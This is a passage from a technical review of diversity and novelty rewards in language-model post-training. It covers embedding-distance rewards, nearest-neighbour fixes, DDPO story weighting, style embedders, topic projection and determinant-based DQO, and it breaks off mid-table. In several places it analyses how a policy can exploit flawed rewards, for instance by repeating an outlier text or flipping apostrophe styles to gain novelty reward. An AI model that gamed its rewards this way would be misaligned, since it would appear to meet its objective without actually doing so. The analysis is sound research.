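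A second novelty term penalised n-gram overlap with earlier outputs, measured by self-BLEU. Both terms had a weight of 1.0, and a small bonus encouraged randomness in word choice. In one of their two tasks, Hong and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a public classifier's estimate of the probability that an output was gibberish. The classifier checks for random characters, word salad ("22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai") and broken grammar. These are faults of form, so it may well miss the fluent nonsense that scored highly in the CommonGen tests.

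Training with the combined reward at a sampling temperature of 0.7 gave more varied outputs than training without the novelty terms at 2.0. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the n-gram term raised embedding diversity as well as lexical diversity, so some of the gain in embedding diversity did not require rewarding embedding distance. Using all the terms together gave the highest diversity.

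### How an outlier keeps its reward

Zhao and colleagues showed what goes wrong as the history grows. Suppose a text has an average distance D from the t texts before it, and the policy then writes an exact copy. The copy is at distance 0 from the original and as far from everything else as the original was, so its average distance is

(t × D + 0)/(t + 1) = D − D/(t + 1)

The copy earns only D/(t + 1) less reward than the original. Since D can't exceed 2, the loss after 100,000 outputs is at most 0.00002. Zhao and colleagues derive matching bounds for near-copies and conclude that a policy that finds one very unusual text can keep producing it for almost the full reward.

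The table shows an example in which copies of a text are added to a history of 999 earlier texts, all with embeddings at right angles to its own. It gives the novelty that the next copy would earn under three rules.

| Copies already in the history | Average distance from all texts | Average distance from the nearest 16 | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
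| 1 | 0.999 | 0.938 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.984 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

With one copy in the history, average distance gives 0.999 and nearest-neighbour distance gives 0. It takes 999 copies to halve the average.

The effect on training depends on how the reward for repeating an outlier compares with the reward for writing something else. Suppose the history holds 1,000 ordinary texts that are 0.6 apart on average, and the outlier is at distance 1 from all of them. If the reward is the average distance from the whole history, another copy of the outlier earns more than a new ordinary text until there are 400 copies, which is 29% of the history. A longer history doesn't help, because with 40,000 ordinary texts the threshold is 16,000 copies, still 29%. If the reward instead uses the average distance from the nearest 16 texts, and an ordinary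 text's nearest 16 are also about 0.6 away, another copy earns less than a new ordinary text once there are seven copies.

There is a geometric reason for the difference. For embeddings of length 1, the average distance from the whole history simplifies to

1 − φ(x) · μ

where μ is the mean of all earlier embeddings. The reward therefore depends on the history only through a single vector. It is highest for texts pointing directly away from μ, and it can't distinguish a region the policy has never visited from one it has visited a hundred times, if both lie at the same angle to μ.

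The n-gram term doesn't have this weakness. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the reference texts, so an exact copy overlaps completely however long the history is. In Hong and colleagues' full reward, an exact copy of an outlier would still earn the embedding reward but lose the n-gram reward. The weakness is therefore greatest for rewordings of the outlier, which share fewer n-grams with it.

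### The nearest sixteen

Zhao and colleagues replaced the average over the whole history with an average over the k most similar texts in it:

B(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summing over the k texts x′ closest to x

They used k = 16 and proved that after k near-copies the reward is close to its minimum of −1, however long the history is. The proof assumes that each copy is added to the history before the policy generates the next one. But they trained on batches of 256, so if outputs are added only after scoring, a whole batch of copies can get a high reward once before the penalty applies at the next step.

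The new method's outputs did spread out more. Zhao and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and plotted how they moved during training. The outputs from Hong and colleagues' method spread mostly in one direction, as the formula with μ would suggest, while those from the new method covered the space more evenly. The new method's Vendi score, which is computed from embeddings, was 45% to 54% higher at three matched success rates (the share of outputs that passed the classifier's threshold). Its mean pairwise distance was only 5% to 13% higher, which also suggests that this measure is not very sensitive to differences in diversity.

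However, these scores were computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same embedder that supplied the reward, and no human raters judged variety. N-gram measures of variety also improved, but both methods rewarded n-gram novelty too.

### Separating the two changes

Zhao and colleagues also changed how training uses the main score. Hong and colleagues' reward always increases with that score, whereas the new method only requires the average score to reach a threshold, an approach called constrained optimisation. The weight on the score rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once the average reaches it, which leaves more room to optimise the policy for novelty. This resembles a quality gate, but it applies to the average over many outputs instead of to each one. Zhao and colleagues treated the gibberish score in the same way, which made little difference by itself.

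The effects of the two changes can be partly separated, because Zhao and colleagues also ran versions with only one change. Each row of the table is an average of three runs, and the Vendi scores are rescaled.

| Main score | Texts in the novelty average | Success rate | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised | All | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Threshold | All | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
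| Threshold | Nearest 1 | 0.682 | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| Threshold | Nearest 16 | 0.686 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Maximised | All | 0.444 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| Maximised | Nearest 16 | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| Threshold | Nearest 16 | 0.485 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

At a success rate of about 0.69, switching to a threshold raises the Vendi score from 0.084 to 0.117. Replacing the full average with the nearest 16 then adds only 0.006, less than the standard error of either figure. At the lower success rates, where the changes are made in the reverse order, the nearest-neighbour reward adds 0.019 and the threshold then adds 0.026. So the nearest-neighbour reward seems to help by itself, but the threshold accounts for more of the improvement in both comparisons, and nearly all of it in the first. The two-dimensional plots compare only the complete methods, so they can't show which change spread the outputs.

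The policy in the second row was rewarded for average distance, and it has the highest mean pairwise distance in the table, above the complete method's 0.391, though its Vendi score is slightly lower. Evaluating these runs on mean pairwise distance alone would suggest that the repair made things worse.

The nearest-neighbour reward also conflicted more with the main score. When Zhao and colleagues added it to Hong and colleagues' method without changing any weights, the success rate fell from 0.692 to 0.481. A weight tuned for one distance rule therefore needs retuning for the other, even with the same embedder.

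### Distance from a fixed set of base-model responses

A comparison set doesn't have to grow. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, measured novelty as the distance from what an unmodified model would have written. Their method, SEPO, involves no training of the model. It searches for ten system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that make one model behave in ten different ways, and picks one at random for each response. To score a response y to a prompt x, they embedded it with bge-m3 and took the distance to the closest of the base model's responses to the same prompt:

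novelty(y) = min (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(r))), over all r in Rₓ

Rₓ is the set of base-model responses to x, ten of them in the comparison of metrics. Empty responses get a novelty of zero. Without that rule, an empty response could count as novel, because its embedding would probably be some distance from that of any real answer. The diversity score, a mean pairwise distance, includes empty responses like any others.

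Chen and colleagues used this quantity only for evaluation. To select system prompts, they had the model write short responses under two prompts and calculated how much the probabilities it assigned to the same tokens differed between them. Each round added the candidate whose smallest difference from the default instruction and the prompts already chosen was largest, provided that its responses passed a quality threshold. This is also a nearest-neighbour rule, but it uses a different distance. The search used bge-m3 to group the candidate system prompts so that it didn't concentrate on similar ones, but not to embed the responses.

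SEPO never optimised the embedding score, so a rise in that score is better evidence than it is in *DiveR-CT*. With Qwen3-1.7B on one set of open-ended questions, SEPO's responses had an average novelty of 0.205, against 0.000 for the base model. The base model scored zero because its responses were compared with themselves. A fresh batch from the base model would score above zero, but probably below 0.114, the mean pairwise distance among its responses, and so well below SEPO's score.

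Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several responses and their probabilities at once, had the highest embedding novelty for every model and dataset, but usually the lowest quality.

Chen and colleagues also compared embedding novelty with ratings by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The correlation was 0.79 across all 58,090 responses, but 0.38 among the ten responses that one method gave to the same prompt. The two measures mostly agreed on which prompts drew unusual answers, but agreed much less on which answer to a given prompt was the most unusual. The lower figure is the relevant one for training with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. The choice of embedder mattered less. Scores from bge-m3, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2 correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 across responses.

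The choice of text to embed also matters, because system prompts with distant embeddings do not necessarily make the model behave differently. In one test, Chen and colleagues generated 640 system prompts and chose ten by the distance between the prompts' embeddings. Gemini rated the novelty of Qwen3-1.7B's responses at 2.70 out of 5. When they instead chose from the same 640 by how the model's responses changed, the rating was 3.32.

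A reward based on distance from a fixed set would have the advantage of giving a response the same novelty score whenever the policy writes it, but for the same reason it would not penalise repetition.

### Costs of nearest-neighbour rewards

With k = 1, a single text written by chance early in training can leave the next text of that kind with almost no reward, even if 100,000 other outputs are nothing like it. Averaging over more neighbours reduces this effect, as *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) notes for a similar reward used in generating crystal structures, but it also means the first few copies of a text still earn some reward. In *DiveR-CT*'s tests, 16 neighbours gave slightly more variety than one. The right k also depends on the size of the comparison set, since in a group of eight responses, k = 16 would average over all the others.

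An average over the whole history requires storing only μ and a count, which together take 385 numbers for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A nearest-neighbour reward requires storing every embedding. Zhao and colleagues generated 256 × 2,000 = 512,000 outputs per run, so the full history takes about 0.8 gigabytes at 384 four-byte numbers per output. Comparing the last batch of 256 with all of it requires about 50 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor does in well under a second. With the largest Qwen3 embedder, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the history would take 8.4 gigabytes. The storage and computation are manageable for short runs, but they grow with every output.

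One way to limit them is to shrink the comparison set. *ExTra* (2026) keeps a separate memory for each prompt, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) keeps only the 4,096 most recent correct answers. Discarding old texts also prevents a chance output from permanently lowering the novelty reward for similar texts. However, a text that has left the memory counts as new again, so a policy could in principle keep earning the reward by cycling through a fixed set of texts slightly larger than the memory.

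Another option is to summarise the history in more detail than a mean does. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* also tests an "elliptical" bonus:

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), where Σ = I + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over past correct answers

I is the identity matrix, and Σ records how often earlier answers have pointed in each direction. The size of Σ depends on the number of dimensions in the vectors, not on the number of answers. In the example with 999 texts at right angles, m copies of the outlier reduce the bonus to 1/√(1 + m), which is 0.71 after one copy and 0.24 after 16. Like the nearest-neighbour rules but unlike the average, this bonus penalises repetition regardless of how many unrelated texts the history contains.

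The nearest-neighbour reward did worst of three novelty measures in that paper's tests on mathematics problems, which used vectors from a language model's internal states instead of a sentence embedder. It averaged 47.4 over five benchmarks, against 48.1 for the elliptical bonus and 48.9 for random network distillation, which treats a text as new if a small network poorly predicts another network's output for it. Training without any novelty reward averaged 45.6, or 47.3 with four times as many steps.

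## Separate rewards for new content and new style

General-purpose embeddings reflect both content and style, so a policy can gain distance by changing either. Some tasks call for only one, such as new plots for a novel outline or a new voice for an advert that keeps the same message. To reward only one, a designer can use an embedder trained to represent style, or subtract the topic from a general-purpose embedding and measure what remains.

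### Weighting stories by how unusual they are

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used separate embedders for content and style. They trained on a fixed collection of human stories with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Given a preferred and a less preferred response to the same prompt, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model.

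Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight. The diversified version, DDPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight δ that depends on how unusual the preferred story is:

L = −δ log σ( β log [p(w)/p₀(w)] − β log [p(l)/p₀(l)] )

Here w is the preferred story, l is the other story, p is the policy's probability for a story, and p₀ is the frozen copy's. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β is set to 0.1. A pair with δ = 2 counts as much as two ordinary pairs.

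The weight starts from the story's deviation, which is its average cosine distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. Chung and colleagues then stretch the deviations for each prompt so that they run from 0 to 1, and scale them so that they add up to the number of stories. With invented distances for four stories, the steps look like this:

| Story | Average distance from the others | Stretched to 0–1 | Weight δ |
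|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.29 |

If story 1 is preferred in its pair, the model learns nothing from that pair, however good the story is. Stretching also makes the weights independent of the embedder's range, since shrinking every distance to 30% of its value leaves them unchanged. The drawback is that four nearly identical stories get weights as far apart as four very different ones.

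When a prompt has only two stories, they are equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1, as in ordinary DPO. At least half of the training prompts have only two stories, so the diversity signal comes entirely from the rest.

Semantic deviation uses jina-embeddings-v3, a general-purpose embedder, and style deviation uses an embedder trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author. A combined version takes the square root of the product of the two stretched deviations, so a story that ranks lowest on either one gets a weight of zero.

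Chung and colleagues made the same change to ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), a related method that doesn't use the frozen copy. The weight multiplies both terms of ORPO's loss, one for ordinary training on the preferred response and one that compares the two responses' odds.

### Results on creative writing

The stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others reply with stories. The training set had 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts, averaging about 500 words each, and the preferred story in each pair was the one with more upvotes. Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then sampled four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured quality with a model trained to predict upvotes, whose predictions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the real scores. They measured diversity as mean pairwise distance under the same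 two embedders used to compute the weights.

In the plot of the main results, the best model was Llama with the combined weighting. Its stories were about as semantically diverse as the human stories and slightly less diverse in style. Its quality score was just below that of GPT-4o prompted to avoid repeating itself. In most of the other DDPO runs, quality held steady or rose compared with DPO, but it fell for Llama with semantic weighting and for Mistral with style weighting.

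One-sentence plot summaries make the difference from GPT-4o easy to see. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now.", three of GPT-4o's four stories are about a new king or heir who doubts himself, and the fourth is about a newly promoted manager with the same problem. The combined model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, though the summary of the diving story doesn't mention a king.

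Even the models trained with plain DPO were more diverse than GPT-4o, which Chung and colleagues attribute to the variety of the human stories, so much of this contrast is not due to the weighting. Comparing DDPO with DPO isolates the effect of the weighting, and that difference was smaller. Five of the researchers compared sets of four stories for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each set. The table shows the share of comparisons each side won. The rest were too hard to decide.

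| Question | DDPO vs GPT-4o | DDPO vs DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |

The quality difference from DPO was not significant. For diversity, Chung and colleagues report p < 0.001, but they tested the two percentages as separate samples when both come from the same 50 comparisons. A sign test on 31 wins against 13 gives p of about 0.01, which is weaker but still reasonable evidence. The judges also hardly agreed on this question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Against GPT-4o, alpha was 0.95.

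The judges read 100-word summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the stories themselves. The summaries made the task manageable but removed style from the comparison, so the only evidence of greater style diversity is the style embedder's own score. They also hid clumsy prose and missing endings. For example, one DDPO sample includes the sentence "Admiral Elys noticed the admiral's eyes glaze over in horror", although the scene has only one admiral.

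In the ablations, Chung and colleagues limited how many stories per prompt the model could learn from. The combined weighting kept its diversity advantage over DPO at every limit, with little loss of quality except when the limit was four. They suspect that too many preferred stories then had a weight of zero, which is plausible because one of the four stories can score zero for content and another for style. Raising all weights below 0.1 to 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but lost some of the added diversity, mostly semantic. Choosing better preferred stories also restored quality but again reduced diversity somewhat.

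Both repaired versions were still more diverse than DivPO, an earlier method that keeps only unusual responses from among the best ones. DivPO often had slightly better quality, perhaps because of that selection.

### A less successful repetition

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with DDPO on data they selected themselves. The stories' mean pairwise distance, halved to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.125 for the standard instruction-tuned model to 0.236, the highest of any model they tested, but the stories were much worse. A language model judged only 1.7% of them complete, against 72.6% for the standard model, and 60% contained comments that were not part of the story.

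Human readers, who saw full stories this time, rated them 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for diversity. The diversity rating was barely higher than the 2.82 they gave a rival method whose stories were only 0.135 apart. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers hesitate to call a set diverse when its stories are poor.

It isn't clear that the deviation weighting caused the failure. The paper reports no plain DPO run for comparison, and another of its models, trained further on novels and stories without any diversity objective, completed only 11% of its stories. Training on human fiction may by itself teach a model to write openings without endings. Still, the failure casts doubt on the quality wins from the summary-based evaluation.

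### Whether one kind of variety brings the other

Chung and colleagues say that semantic weighting raises semantic diversity and style weighting raises style diversity, but they give no figures for how each weighting affects the other kind of diversity. They also say that semantic weighting was more likely than style weighting to improve measures of surface wording, such as n-gram diversity. "Semantic" deviation therefore partly reflects wording, as one would expect from a general-purpose embedder.

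An experiment by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos gives a clearer answer for online training, where the reward is computed on the policy's own stories. They used GRPO with groups of ten stories. A language model labels each story's genre, tone and style (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue) and lists its named entities, such as characters and places. The rewards are highest when the labels are spread evenly over the group and the names don't repeat. In a second run, they replaced these four rewards with pairwise cosine distance. The table gives the average scores of the resulting stories on a scale from 0 to 1.

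| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for distance | Rewarded for labels and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.174 | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Genre variety | 0.413 | 0.546 | 0.606 |
| Named-entity variety | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.902 |
| Tone variety | 0.532 | 0.360 | 0.667 |
| Style variety | 0.546 | 0.237 | 0.644 |

The run in the last column scores highest on the four measures it was trained on, as expected. The run rewarded for distance is more informative. Its stories became more varied in genre but much less varied in tone and style. The quality reward, which both runs also had, may have caused part of this decline by favouring one safe way of telling a story, but the distance reward did not prevent it. The separate rewards also produced almost as much embedding distance as optimising for it directly.

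Embedding distance can also come mainly from style. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) adapted Chung and colleagues' idea to GRPO by multiplying each answer's quality score by its average distance from the rest of its group. They trained Qwen3-8B using distances from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and measured diversity with a different embedder, over 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. A separate classifier counted how many of the 64 answers were distinct in meaning.

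| Model | Mean pairwise distance | Distinct answers out of 64 | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.123 | 18.1 | 90.5 |
| Rewarded for distance within the group | 0.260 | 37.1 | 87.5 |
| Also rewarded for distance from the original model's answers | 0.340 | 33.4 | 77.3 |

The first reward doubled the number of distinct answers, so it clearly did more than change the style. Adding the second reward raised the embedding distance further, but it did not increase the number of distinct answers, and quality dropped by ten points. Models trained this way also became terse. When asked what a time traveller notices first, the original model wrote a paragraph about shimmering skies, floating platforms and humming drones, while the trained model wrote one line about a neon sky and flickering advertisements. Both answers describe a futuristic city, and much of the difference is in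 length and tone.

A semantic weighting based on another general-purpose embedder would probably have the same weakness. A separate style distance would at least show the change, so a designer could decide whether to reward it.

Both distances may miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined stories' emotional arcs and types of opening. The arcs and openings still became more uniform under training methods meant to preserve diversity. Other researchers had evaluated those methods with lexical and embedding measures.

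### Does a style embedder isolate style?

Chung and colleagues used the style embedder from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022). It was trained on triplets of Reddit messages, two by one author and the third by someone else, to place the two messages by the same author closer together. Each person tends to write about the same things, so an embedder trained this way can recognise an author by topic. Wegmann and colleagues countered this by taking the third message from the same conversation as the first, where the topic is roughly the same.

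To measure how much this helped, they trained other versions in which the third message came from the same subreddit (a forum on one subject) or from anywhere in the data. The table shows how often each version picked the right author, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Third message in training | Tested within a conversation | Tested on messages from anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 0.68 | 0.70 |
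| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Anywhere | 0.59 | 0.77 |

When topic stops being a useful clue, the accuracy of the version trained without any control falls by 0.18, so most of its apparent skill came from topic. The version trained within conversations loses only 0.02, so it relies much less on topic, but its accuracy of 0.68 means it often fails to recognise an author.

However, texts from the same conversation don't always share content, because two people in one thread can say quite different things. *StyleDistance* (2024) criticises earlier style embedders for this reason and finds that their vectors still contain content. It trains its own embedder on synthetic pairs of texts with controlled content that differ in one of 40 style features, which made the embedder significantly more independent of content.

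Another problem is what the embedder counts as style. Wegmann and colleagues found that their embedder responds to punctuation, including whether a writer uses straight or curly apostrophes. In reinforcement learning, a policy might increase its style-novelty reward simply by switching between the two. DDPO is less vulnerable because it embeds only existing human stories, and the policy can't search for text that raises the score. But a story could still get a higher weight because of the type of apostrophe its author's keyboard produces.

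The embedder was also built for short messages. It is based on RoBERTa, a language model with a 512-token limit, so it probably doesn't process the last part of an average 500-word story.

### Subtracting the topic

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) kept a general-purpose embedder and removed the topic from its vectors. Their generator received a goal, such as persuading the reader to exercise daily, and wrote several texts for it in sequence. The goals were varied, but the texts tended to follow the same pattern, so the researchers wanted to reward differences in style alone.

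They embed an example text for every goal in the training batch. A standard procedure called QR decomposition turns these embeddings into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q, which span the same subspace. From Q they compute a projection matrix P and subtract the projected part of each text's embedding φ:

P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

φ_style = φ − φP

The novelty reward for each new text is one minus its highest cosine similarity to any earlier text in the sequence, computed on φ_style. This is the distance from the new text to its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones.

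In a two-dimensional example, the first dimension represents topic and the second represents style. The goals are exercise, with embedding (1, 0), and saving money, with embedding (−1, 0). Both lie on the first axis, so φP keeps only the first number of an embedding, and the subtraction sets that number to zero.

| Text | Embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| A: exercise, chatty | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
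| B: saving money, chatty | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| C: exercise, formal | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

Before the subtraction, A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28, so the distance between them is 1.28. Afterwards their vectors are identical and the distance is 0. The distance between A and C, which share a topic, rises from 0.72 to 2, the maximum. C was closer to A than B was, but now B is closer, and writing B after A gets no novelty reward.

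Beutel and colleagues compared rewards with and without the subtraction on two tasks, training three models for each. The untrained generator is included for reference.

| Model | Task 1: full distance | Task 1: style distance | Task 2: full distance | Task 2: style distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for full distance | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Rewarded for style distance | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |
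| Untrained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the topic raised style distance by about a quarter on both tasks and left full distance almost unchanged. This is the intended effect, but the ranges overlap and there were only three runs. The style score uses the same subtraction as the reward, so it can't be used to check whether the remaining distance measures style. The untrained generator had the highest style distance on both tasks, so the reward reduced but did not prevent the loss of variety during training.

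### What the subtraction leaves behind

The subtraction removes only the directions that the goals span, so it may leave some differences in content. Every text in a sequence has the same goal, but if that goal is to urge exercise, one text might be about running and another about swimming. If the goals don't cover that difference, it would count as style. The method is therefore better described as removing the assigned topics than as isolating style.

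The subtraction can also remove too much: if the goal examples all have the same tone, it removes part of that tone along with the content. The result also depends on the batch, since the distance between the same two texts can change depending on which other goals are in the batch.

Cosine distance is also a problem because it ignores the length of the vectors left after the subtraction. Suppose two texts have embeddings (0.9998, 0.02) and (0.9998, −0.02). Their cosine distance is only 0.0008, but the subtraction leaves (0, 0.02) and (0, −0.02), whose cosine distance is 2. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so the effect will rarely be this extreme, but a small difference that barely affected the distance between the full embeddings can dominate the distance between what remains.

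Research on removing social biases from embeddings shows more clearly what linear projections can achieve. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single well-chosen projection can stop a linear classifier from separating two classes of text. Repeated projections increase the risk of damaging other information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes methods that guarantee that no linear classifier can recover a concept, but that tend to remove useful information too. This guarantee does not carry over to the method of Beutel and colleagues, which removes whatever directions its goal examples span rather than directions chosen for a particular concept.

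Even when no linear classifier can recover an attribute from embeddings, a nonlinear one still might. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (2024) reports that simple three-layer networks recovered most of the bias that linear methods were supposed to have removed. Topic information can survive in the same way and affect distances. Suppose that after a projection, texts about exercise lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and texts about money at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both topics have the same average, and no straight line separates them. Yet every exercise text is at cosine distance 1 from every money text, while two texts on the same topic are at distance 0 or 2.

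A more direct test would use the same passages rewritten in different styles. *Style or Content?* (2026) does this for style classifiers. It freezes the classifier, trains a linear map on its internal vectors and checks whether the mapped vectors can be used to match a passage to its version in another style. If they can, the classifier's vectors still contain information about content. Designers could run this test on a style embedder or on projected vectors before using either as a reward, although a linear map would miss traces of content like those in the last example.

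## Rewarding the volume that a group of answers spans

A novelty reward can also score a whole group of answers at once instead of using one distance at a time. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) treat the embeddings of a group's answers as the edges of a box and reward the policy for the box's volume. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), uses a general-purpose embedder, so any advantage over earlier rewards has to come from how it computes the reward from the embeddings.

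### The determinant as a squared volume

Suppose a group has k responses with embeddings φ₁ to φₖ, all of length 1. Their cosine similarities form a k × k matrix L, with φᵢ · φⱼ in row i and column j. The determinant det(L) is the square of the volume of the box whose edges are the embeddings. These edges usually don't meet at right angles.

For two responses with similarity c, the determinant is

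det(L) = 1 − c²

For two responses, the determinant is 1 when their embeddings are at right angles and 0 when they are identical. The two book suggestions in the rainy-afternoon example have a similarity of 0.96, so their determinant is 0.08. Adding a third response multiplies the determinant by the squared distance of its embedding from the plane that contains the first two. A single duplicate therefore makes the volume zero, however different the other answers are. DQO avoids this by using det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

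The argument for preferring a determinant to an average comes from *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained several policies together. A population can split into a few clusters of near-copies and still have a high mean pairwise distance, while its determinant is low. For unit vectors, the reason is visible in the formula for the average. If s is the sum of the k embeddings, then

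mean pairwise distance = 1 − (|s|² − k) / (k(k − 1))

Only the length of s matters, so very different arrangements can have the same average. The table compares groups of four.

| Group of four embeddings | Mean pairwise distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0 | 5 |
| Two pairs of duplicates, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 5 |
| Tetrahedron (evenly spread in three dimensions) | 1.33 | 12.7 |
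| Two pairs of duplicates, at right angles | 0.67 | 9 |
| Four different answers, all with similarity 1/3 | 0.67 | 13.9 |
| Four different answers, all at right angles | 1 | 16 |

The opposite pairs and the tetrahedron both reach the highest possible average for four vectors, because their embeddings sum to zero. Their determinants differ clearly, but the opposite pairs get the same determinant as four copies of one answer, since a vector pointing backwards along a line adds no new direction. This flaw is probably minor in practice, because answers to the same prompt rarely have opposite embeddings. The pairs at right angles are more realistic, and there too the group with duplicates has a lower determinant but the same average.

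The determinant also gives a steadier incentive to find more ideas. Among eight answers, going from one idea to two gives 57% of the possible rise in average distance, and going from four to eight gives only 14%. With log det(L + I), the steps to two, four and eight ideas give 31%, 35% and 34% of the rise if the ideas' embeddings are at right angles, and 41%, 34% and 24% if different ideas have a similarity of 0.7. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes a related effect in image generation, where maximising the log-determinant pushes samples apart mainly along the directions in which the batch has collapsed.

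### From a group score to a reward for each answer

For each prompt x, the policy samples k responses, and the basic objective is to maximise the average of

Σ r(x, yᵢ) + α log det(L) − β KL

Here r is the quality score and α is the weight on diversity. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Chen and colleagues show that when α equals β, the ideal distribution gives each group of answers a probability proportional to the squared volume of a box. Each edge of the box is one answer's embedding multiplied by √(exp(r/α) p₀(y)), where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for that answer. The answer's meaning sets the direction of the edge, and its quality helps set the length. Statisticians call this kind of distribution over sets a determinantal point process. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) also builds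 one from embeddings scaled by quality.

However, a policy can't reach this ideal, because it samples each response independently. If there are four equally good ideas and the policy gives each a probability of one quarter, a group of four responses contains all of them only 9% of the time. DQO can spread the policy's probability over more answers, but the samples in a group are still independent.

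Two practical problems remain. The first is that log det(L) falls towards minus infinity as soon as two answers nearly coincide, which destabilises training, and adding the identity matrix fixes this. The second is that the determinant belongs to the whole group, and GRPO ignores a bonus that every response shares, as Fu, Cao and colleagues note in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026). Chen and colleagues were concerned with noise in the updates. Their solution is to give response i only the difference that it makes:

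dᵢ = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without response i. The subtracted term doesn't depend on response i, so it reduces the noise without changing the average update.

This reward has a simpler form. A standard identity lets us replace the k × k matrix with one that has a row for each number in the embedding:

det(L + I) = det(I + Σ φⱼφⱼᵀ), summing over all j

Let A be the sum of φⱼφⱼᵀ over every response except i, and write φ for the embedding of response i. Adding φ changes the determinant by a known factor:

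det(I + A + φφᵀ) = det(I + A) × (1 + φᵀ(I + A)⁻¹φ)

Dividing by det(I + A) and taking the logarithm gives

dᵢ = log(1 + φᵀ(I + A)⁻¹φ)

The matrix A records which directions the other answers cover. The expression φᵀ(I + A)⁻¹φ is the square of the elliptical bonus from *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, computed from the other answers in the group instead of a history of correct answers.

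The next table shows the reward in a group of four when some of the other answers are exact copies and the rest are at right angles.

| Other copies in the group | DQO reward dᵢ | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 |

Under DQO, the first copy lowers the reward by 61% of its range, compared with 33% under average distance. However, DQO's range is only 0.47 wide, and its reward cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, whatever the group size. Chen and colleagues prove a looser upper limit of log(1 + k), which grows slowly with group size.

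### Recommending a city

Chen and colleagues first tested DQO on a prompt asking for a city to visit and a reason. They trained one model on quality alone, one on quality plus mean pairwise distance, and one on quality plus the determinant, then sampled 100 recommendations from each. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Reward | Cities recommended | Pairs of answers naming the same city |
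|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 94% |
| Quality and pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 37% |
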